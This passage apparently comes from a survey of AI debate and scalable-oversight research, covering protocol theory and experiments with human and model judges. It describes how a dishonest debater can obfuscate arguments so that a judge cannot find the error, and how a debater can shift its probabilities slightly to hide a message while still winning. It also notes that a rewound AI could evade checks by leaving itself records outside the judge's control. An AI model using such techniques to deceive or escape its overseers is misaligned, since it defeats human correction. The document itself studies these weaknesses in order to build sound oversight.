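Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims, supports each of these with ten more, and supports each of those with another ten. Her answer follows only if all 1,000 claims at the bottom are true. Exactly one is false, and neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob may know for other reasons that the answer is wrong, but he has to choose one claim to dispute in each round. If the claims all look equally suspect, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false one, and he loses if he doesn't reach it.

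Unlike the bank, which knew where it had hidden bad loans in its products, Alice does not know where her error is, so questioning her will not reveal it.

The judge cannot reject every long argument, because an honest debater may need one too. A dishonest opponent can then claim that the honest argument contains an error he cannot find, just as an honest Bob would say of a dishonest argument. Checking a few steps usually won't show the judge which kind of argument it is, because almost every step in a dishonest argument is also correct. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is equally likely to have no errors or exactly one. If he checks 100 of its 1,000 steps and finds them all correct, the probability that it has no errors rises only from 50% to about 53%.

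Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. When Bob picks one of these ranges, she splits it again. The smaller factor lies among about $2^{1024}$ candidates, so if Bob guesses a half each time, his chance of finding it is about one in $2^{1024}$. If he always knew which half to pick, he could factor the number in about 1,024 rounds.

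They do not expect this example to defeat a debate, because an honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The judge would then have a reason to treat the two arguments differently. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 may include a fast factoring method, which would remove the example but not the general problem.

Debaters with limited computation can therefore establish much less than unlimited ones. With cross-examination, unlimited debaters can settle any problem in NEXP. Barnes and Christiano conclude that polynomial-time debaters can establish only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a fast randomised algorithm can check a written proof. The judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it fails only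 if many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to justify it in steps that a layperson can check.

### Writing out the whole argument

The protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out every step. They limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge, while the liar can have unlimited computing power.

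They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, for example, one question might be whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict the oracle's answers, so people only have to answer the questions the judge asks. Because nobody can inspect the black box, the algebraic methods that let a referee check a single prover no longer work in general, but competition between two provers still works.

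If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocol is the cross-examination from the previous section, applied to a computation of $T$ steps that includes Alice's predictions of human judgments. The judge checks the step that Bob disputes, asking a person at most one question.

The honest debater needs time of order $T\log T$, slightly more than the computation itself takes. The judge needs time of order $\ell\log T$ for a question of length $\ell$. As with the circuit, the honest debater always wins, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computation.

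People often disagree about such judgments, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the oracle's answers to be random. Alice might predict that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a study. The two debaters generate a random number together, so neither can control it, and use it to pick the oracle's answer, which is "flawed" with probability three quarters. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge asks many raters and compares their answers with Alice's prediction. If he never objects, the judge accepts the final answer.

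This version requires that the result not be too sensitive to the judgments. If every oracle probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability that the computation ends in "yes" must change by at most $K\delta$. The judge then accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates reduces the error probability to about 2%.

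The judge asks on the order of $K^2$ questions, however long the computation is, but that number can still be large. The judge samples the disputed step $192d^2\log 100$ times, where $d=150K$, which is about 20 million ratings even for $K=1$. The researchers also verified the theorem in Lean, with different constants.

The main restriction is that people must be able, in principle, to check the whole argument step by step. An AI may solve a problem with shortcuts that people cannot follow. If its solution takes a million steps and a solution that people can check takes the cube of that number, Alice would have to write out $10^{18}$ steps.

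*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, considers letting Alice write only the short version and expand whichever step Bob disputes. This saves a lot of work if Bob can tell which step is wrong, but Alice can obfuscate the argument again by choosing steps whose truth neither debater knows. The post proposes that Bob test Alice on related problems whose solutions he has secretly planted. If she cannot solve them, she probably cannot justify her own steps either. The test works for some kinds of problem but not others.

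### Putting probabilities on the steps

In Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is "yes".
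2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim.

Let $\hat p_k$ be Bob's earlier probability for the claim now under discussion. The protocol draws truth values $z_k$ for the subclaims from Bob's new probabilities, and $M(z_k)$ is 1 if those values make the claim true and 0 otherwise. Alice's payoff for the round is

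$$r_k=\rho^{-k}A_k\bigl(M(z_k)-\hat p_k\bigr)$$

where $A_k$ is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. At the last level, the person's judgment replaces $M(z_k)$. The rounds count down to zero, and $\rho$ is usually greater than 1, so later rounds carry more weight. Alice also gets a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

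In the example with 1,000 claims, Bob gives Alice's false answer a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. At the next two levels he raises this to 0.99 and 0.999. His probabilities are consistent from level to level, and the person who checks the chosen claim at the end finds it true 999 times out of 1,000. If Alice says that 0.999 is too low, she usually wins 0.001 but occasionally loses 0.999, so on average she gains nothing from an error that neither debater can locate.

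An honest Alice needs an argument that is not too fragile. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being answered wrongly, with any pattern of dependence between the errors. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, whatever $\epsilon$ is,

$$\Pr[\text{the combined answer changes}]\le\rho\,\epsilon$$

This condition must hold at every step the debate might reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho=4$. If an argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, $\rho=10$. Without stability, Bob could hide a large error about the main claim by spreading it over many small errors about the subclaims.

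The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The revision of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. It proves two guarantees for a debate of depth $d$:

- **Honest prover:** if Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, her expected payoff is at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, however much computing power Bob has.
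- **Honest estimator:** for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob limits her average payoff to $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error $\eta$. This holds even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated.

The second guarantee works because Bob can choose probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the true answers. His strategy needs a circuit of size of order

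$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

which can consult Alice's strategy at every gate, where $n$ is the length of the question. Together, the guarantees mean that if Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds almost optimally, her best strategy is to answer nearly all questions correctly.

With ten subclaims per round, $d=3$ and $\rho=4$, useful feedback for training appears after about 64 debates, compared with about 1,000 if Bob disputes claims at random. But the computation Bob needs may cancel this benefit. The formula for ensuring that more than 90% of Alice's answers are correct allows more than $10^{19}$ queries to her strategy for each bit of the question, before including the formula's constant. This is an upper bound, and a trained model might need far less.

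The protocol also rejects a correct argument when every version Alice can find is unstable. If all the steps must be true, $\rho^d$ is the total number of steps, and the saving disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims in Lean and reserving this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Two other limits are harder to avoid. The theorem concerns average performance over a set of questions, so a particular verdict may be wrong. It also proves that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to find him. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which the debate is supposed to discover. Experiments would have to show whether ordinary training can find a good enough estimator.

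### A correct verdict with a hidden message

These guarantees concern the judge's verdict, but a debater may also influence the judge's other beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater whose official task is to win but which also pursues a hidden aim while keeping its chance of winning acceptably high. Since many arguments can win the same debate, it can choose one that serves the hidden aim.

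For example, a debate may be about whether a bridge is unsafe, while one debater also wants to suggest that poor maintenance caused the damage. Even an honest computation can reveal more than anyone asked for. In another of their examples, a program only has to find any marked entry in a list. If three quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list, the entry it finds points to that half with probability 3/4.

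They analyse the version of doubly-efficient debate with random judgments. A hidden fact $Q$ has two possible values. In each round, Alice shifts her reported probability by $\Delta$ in a direction that depends on $Q$, where $\Delta$ is small enough to look like ordinary sampling error. They measure disclosure by the mutual information between $Q$ and everything the judge sees, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about $Q$ that the debate removes.

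They prove that if $\Delta<1/(16d)$, with $d=150K$ as before, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what the computation itself implies. Over $T$ rounds, the amount she discloses is at least of order

$$h\cdot\min\{1,\Delta^2T\}$$

where $h$ is the initial uncertainty about $Q$ in bits. For $K=1$, the largest shift this theorem covers is about 1/2,400, so $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. The disclosure theorem assumes that every step has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 and that the judge is initially uncertain about $Q$. The theorem on winning assumes that Bob is honest and that both debaters take enough samples to estimate each step accurately.

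Mutual information measures what a Bayesian reader with unlimited computing power could learn. A human judge might not notice the pattern, so the theorem does not show that Alice can change a person's beliefs. The danger may be greater if another AI system reads the transcript later.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over the last $W$ rounds. An honest Alice still wins a true case with probability at least 3/5, but if she steadily shifts her reports by $1/(d\sqrt W)$ or more, she wins with probability at most 1/150. $W$ must therefore be greater than 256 for the new check to catch shifts that the original protocol misses. With $W=10{,}000$ and $K=1$, Alice would need about 225 million rounds instead of 5.8 million for $\Delta^2T$ to reach 1, but one challenge would require about 600 billion ratings with the paper's constants. The check also addresses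 only steady shifts, and Alice might hide information in other ways.

### A single prover that the judge can rewind

Every debate described so far needs one debater to argue for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement when the judge controls the machine that runs the AI. The judge saves the AI's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks a different question. Like a forgetful prover in a refereed game, the AI doesn't remember its first answer, so it cannot adapt the second to fit it.

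The protocol checks a computation that includes many human judgments. It requires the result to be $\varepsilon$-robust, meaning that it stays the same even if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judgments change. Suppose the result is a majority vote of 1,000 judgments, and 650 are in favour. Changing any 149 judgments still leaves at least 501 in favour, so the result is $\varepsilon$-robust for $\varepsilon=0.149$.

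The prover carries out the computation, predicts every human judgment and encodes the whole record with an error-correcting code. The judge uses a standard interactive proof to check that the result follows from the predicted judgments, and reads only a few symbols of the encoded record. Before each reading, the judge resets the prover to its state just after it fixed that record. Finally, the judge picks about $1.8/\varepsilon$ of the predictions at random and compares them with real human judgments.

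If the result is wrong but follows from the predictions, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the predictions must be wrong, so a small sample will probably include one of them. In the majority vote, 13 samples miss every wrong prediction with probability at most about 12%. Allowing for errors in the rest of the protocol, Guan and colleagues prove that an honest prover always succeeds and that a dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, succeeds at most 1/3 of the time. Repeating the protocol 26 times reduces the dishonest prover's chance of success to less than one in a trillion.

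The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. After preparing a description of the computation once, the judge needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus $1/\varepsilon$. The protocol uses no cryptography, so the attacks announced in 2026 do not threaten it. An earlier protocol by Lijie Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi also did not need an honest debater, but it required more work from the judge.

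Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on majority votes about images of handwritten digits. A small classifier that saw only six pixels at a time replaced human judgment. In the largest test, the judge made about 80 queries to the classifier instead of 67 million, and took about an eighth of the time needed to calculate the vote directly. The prover took about 59 times as long as the direct calculation. The experiment used only images whose votes were fairly one-sided, with a median $\varepsilon$ of at least 0.3, so it shows how the number of queries and the computing time grow under favourable conditions. It did not test whether real tasks are this robust.

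The guarantee fails if the prover has any memory that the judge cannot rewind. An AI agent that can write to an outside file or send messages to another system could leave itself a record of earlier questions. Robustness is also a strong condition. Alice's argument with 1,000 claims does not meet it, because a single change can reverse the result, and the judge would have to check every claim.

### How large a gap each protocol tolerates

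The table compares the protocols. $T$ is the number of steps in a version of the computation that people can check.

| Protocol | Honest debater | Liar | Judge | Conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with unlimited provers | Unlimited | Unlimited | Polynomial time | The honest debater finds every winning reply | The right answer to any problem in PSPACE |
| Doubly-efficient, fixed judgments | Order $T\log T$ | Unlimited | At most one human judgment | Alice can write out the full argument | The honest debater always wins |
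| Doubly-efficient, random judgments | Order $K^2T\log T$ | Unlimited | Order $K^2$ human judgments | As above, and the result has limited sensitivity $K$ | The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with at most 2/5 |
| Prover-estimator, honest prover | Can answer every subclaim | Unlimited | One human judgment | A stable argument | An expected payoff of at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ |
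| Prover-estimator, honest estimator | More than the liar, by a potentially large factor | Limited | One human judgment | Training finds a good estimator | False answers lower the prover's average payoff |
| Rewinding | A single prover, with time proportional to $T$ | Unlimited | Order $1/\varepsilon$ human judgments | A robust result, and no memory outside the judge's control | A wrong answer passes with probability at most 1/3 |

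Doubly-efficient debate works however much more computing power the liar has than the honest debater, as long as the honest debater can carry out the whole computation in a form that people can check. Rewinding works against an equally powerful liar and needs no honest opponent, but the prover must still carry out that computation, and a few wrong judgments must not change the result.

Among these protocols with limited debaters, only prover-estimator debate can handle an argument too long to write out, but it requires an honest estimator to have more computing power than a dishonest prover. Two copies of the same model might nearly meet this condition if the estimator had extra time, but a weak model overseeing a much stronger one would not. None of the protocols covers a dishonest debater who is much stronger than its opponent and whose argument is too long to write out and depends on every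 step being true.

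## Experiments with limited human and model judges

Real judges' errors partly indicate which theoretical receiver they resemble. If a Bayesian judge understands how evidence reaches her, more evidence cannot make her less accurate on average, and she is right more often when she is more confident. Noisy judges make scattered errors, which a vote among several of them would partly cancel, but a vote may preserve the error of judges who share a bias, because they err in the same direction. A reliable referee has a limited chance of error on every question, whatever the debaters do.

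Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for an answer picked at random and the judge can ask questions. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and no opponent points out the errors.

### Missing information and missing ability

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges hard questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read the stories and could show the judges short verified quotations. Judges chose the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Before 91% of the debates, they gave each answer a probability within five percentage points of 50%.

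A judge who gave probability $p$ to the correct answer after asking for $t$ further rounds scored

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

An honest judge should therefore continue only if she expects another round to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind, so the debaters could not respond to her final reasoning. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts, the honest debater contributed to the error by overlooking an important argument or piece of evidence.

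In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

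A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so the judges who couldn't read it mainly lacked information. They resemble a somewhat noisy Bayesian receiver who learns from each debater what the other left out. Neither experiment tests judges who have all the facts but cannot work out what they imply.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to a summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They describe a similar limit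 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even these designs do not isolate the effect of limited computation. A weaker model may fail on a mathematics problem because it doesn't know a theorem, it can't carry out a long derivation, or its training did not prepare it to judge debates.

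### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Experiments by Carro and colleagues, from October 2026, begin by asking judges what they already believe. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten subjects such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each participant first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The participant then chose between two specific statements on the same subject, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a variant, the final question was about a related point that the debate had not covered.

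The five human experiments had 507 participants, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy. These are the results for people who judged alone:

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Mean confidence, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58 to 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 20.2% | 12.4% | 53 to 57 |
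| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 to 73 |

Only the first gain in accuracy is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests ($p=0.028$). In that group, 19 people moved from wrong to right and only four moved the other way, so random guessing does not explain the gain. But the group's initial accuracy was unusually low. At the end, 53 of 92 people were right, and the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Final accuracy after debate and after consultancy differs by nine percentage points, and the interval for that difference includes zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects mistakes than that it makes a judge reliable.

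Among people who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. This result could come from Bayesians with a strong but mistaken prior or from conservative receivers, who update too little. The design cannot distinguish the two because it does not measure the strength of the evidence in each debate.

The consultancy results fit a Bayesian receiver less well, because judges' confidence rose by 16 points while their accuracy did not improve. The confidence scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so its numbers are not probabilities, but judges with good reason to feel more certain should still be right more often. Confidence was more informative after debates, when about 61% of all judges were right, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75.

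Some of the judges' errors also seem to be independent noise. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied these votes were right about 59% of the time after a debate, and a majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence raised the majority's accuracy to 65.3%, a difference of two panels. Live discussion after the debate did not help, with accuracy at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

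In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people held stronger views, the COVID-19 pandemic. They screened 650 people and recruited 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed 121 factual claims in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, with GPT-4o as debater and consultant.

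Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final difference of about ten points between the two methods was statistically significant ($p<0.01$). The difference was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.2$), although sceptics' accuracy with debate (69.0%) was close to the other group's (71.1%).

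In the consultancy sessions, a single consultant advised the judge. Consultants who correctly opposed a mistaken judge got the judge to switch to the right answer 75% of the time, though those who wrongly opposed a correct judge also got the judge to give up the right answer 51% of the time. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive, but judges often failed to reject arguments for the wrong one.

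The judges' confidence was also poorly calibrated. Their Brier score, the mean squared error of their probability judgments, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did worse than that after consultancy. They resemble biased receivers whose errors an opposing advocate partly corrects.

Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference sources, so a judge may have improved by learning new facts, by seeing an old belief challenged, or both. The 68 judges also took part in several sessions each, so the 448 sessions are weaker evidence than they would be with a different judge in each one. Judges may also have carried what they learned from one claim to the next.

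### Model judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from language models. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% ($p=0.044$). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant ($p=0.068$), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% ($p<0.01$), close to chance. A Bayesian receiver with an accurate model of the debaters would not lose 25 points of accuracy by hearing both sides.

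The researchers then told some model judges to hold a false general belief. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers instructed the judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction.

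The effect of shared bias was clearer in panels of models. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges who were right abandoned their view during discussion 25.8% of the time, while minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs only 17.7% of the time. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas. Because both varied, the experiment does not show which of them mattered.

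Rahman and colleagues had a more favourable result. Model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time after debates about COVID-19, compared with 69.8% for models without personas. The two studies used different claims, models and prompts, so it is not clear why their results differ.

The models in Carro and colleagues' experiment often knew the right answer before the debate, so lack of knowledge probably does not explain the losses. The losses also do not measure limited computation, because the models differ in training as well as size, and a confident false argument can sway a judge that has not run out of computing power.

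### Debaters arguing against their own beliefs

Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie concerns a debater who knows the truth. In most experiments, researchers assign one debater a false answer without checking whether it believes that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured the debaters' beliefs first. They asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, five times each and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other on both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only judge.

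All four models won more often when they defended what they believed. This fits the hypothesis, but the questions have no established right answers, so the experiment cannot show that the judge favoured the truth. The judge may also share many of the debaters' opinions, which would give a model an advantage when it argues for its own view.

The behaviour of the judge, Haiku, makes this a serious possibility. Across repeated debates on the same question with different debaters, it chose the same side about 85% of the time. When the debaters took turns, it also favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. The second speaker can answer the first within the same round, but a judge who allowed for that advantage would not favour the second speaker so consistently. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which ones matched the debater's beliefs, it rated the arguments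 that contradicted those beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Haiku's verdicts therefore did not simply follow argument quality as GPT-5 rated it. In theoretical terms, Haiku most resembles a biased receiver with a strong prior.

### Persuasive force

Some experiments measure how much a speaker changes people's views, without assessing who is right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research.

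The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated subject. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, the gap was still 4.1 points.

The advantage came from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval of −1.7 to 1.6. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims in an average conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims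 for 75%.

These scores don't measure accuracy. A person who moves ten points towards a proposal gets the same score whether they learned something true, believed something false or gave in to a flood of claims. Participants were also poor at detecting false claims. Their impression that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

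The shift in one direction does not by itself rule out a Bayesian receiver, because the facts may have supported these proposals better than most people had assumed. Other findings better fit a receiver with limited attention and memory. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and five to ten months later the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The limit on message length and speed shows that volume matters, but not why. Each additional claim might persuade on its own, more claims might make it likelier that one matters to a particular reader, or a long list might just make the case look strong. Long, fast messages also leave less time to think of objections, so the design does not separate the effects of limited attention from those of limited reasoning. No one argued the other side, so the results are a warning about consultancy and do not show whether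 an equally fast opponent would cancel the effect.

### Accepting only what has been checked

Average accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's reliability. If judges had the 84% accuracy that Michael and colleagues found on every question, a vote among many of them could make errors very rare. But if nearly all judges are right on the same 84% of questions and wrong on the rest, voting would not help, and a dishonest debater would look for the questions that judges get wrong.

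In September 2026, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, proposed a way for a person to question a single model without relying on how convincing it sounds. The claim stays fixed, and the person accepts it only after enough checks have passed. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least $c$. A false claim then passes with probability at most

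$$\bar q=1-c(1-q)$$

The person starts with an evidence value of 1 and divides it by $\bar q$ after each passed check. They accept the claim if the value reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 if they will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. They reject it if a check fails or time runs out first. For a false claim, the expected evidence value never rises above 1, however the model adapts its answers, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

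A true claim must pass every check to be accepted. If the model answers adequately with probability at least $a$ each time, the guaranteed probability of acceptance after $n$ checks is only $(ac)^n$. More checks therefore protect against false claims but weaken the guarantee that true ones are accepted.

Checking a product of two large matrices works well. The person multiplies both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones and compares the results, which exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. With $c$ at about 99% and $a=0.99$, a false claim passes five checks at most 3.3% of the time, and a true claim passes at least 91% of the time.

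Random checks work badly for a conference schedule with 100 requirements, because a single clash may violate only one of them, and a check might then find it just 1% of the time. With $c=0.9$, the person needs more than 300 passes, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is practically zero.

If the assumed values are right, the person in this protocol is a reliable referee by construction. The difficult value is $c$, which has to hold even when the model presents its answers confusingly. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, so a success rate measured with a cooperative model would not be enough to establish $c$.

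Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model, the verifier, questioned another, without the protocol's prescribed checks or evidence threshold. They have not tested the protocol with people. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, as verifier, accepted without revision 101 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 151 correct initial answers and 7 of its 47 wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 6% of cases, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model.

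On 513 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better, with 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones accepted. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder answers or the ability to follow them, but the simulation does not show which.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also aims to give weaker judges simpler points to verify, but it has the models work together to find them.

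Zhang and colleagues suggest an experiment that could separate some of these causes. People would review the same claims under the same time limit in one of three ways: all at once, through small checks on evidence laid out in advance, or through small checks with evidence supplied on request. Comparing the first two conditions would measure the value of smaller checks, and comparing the last two would measure the value of conversation. Recording each check would show whether people went wrong because the evidence was missing or despite having it.
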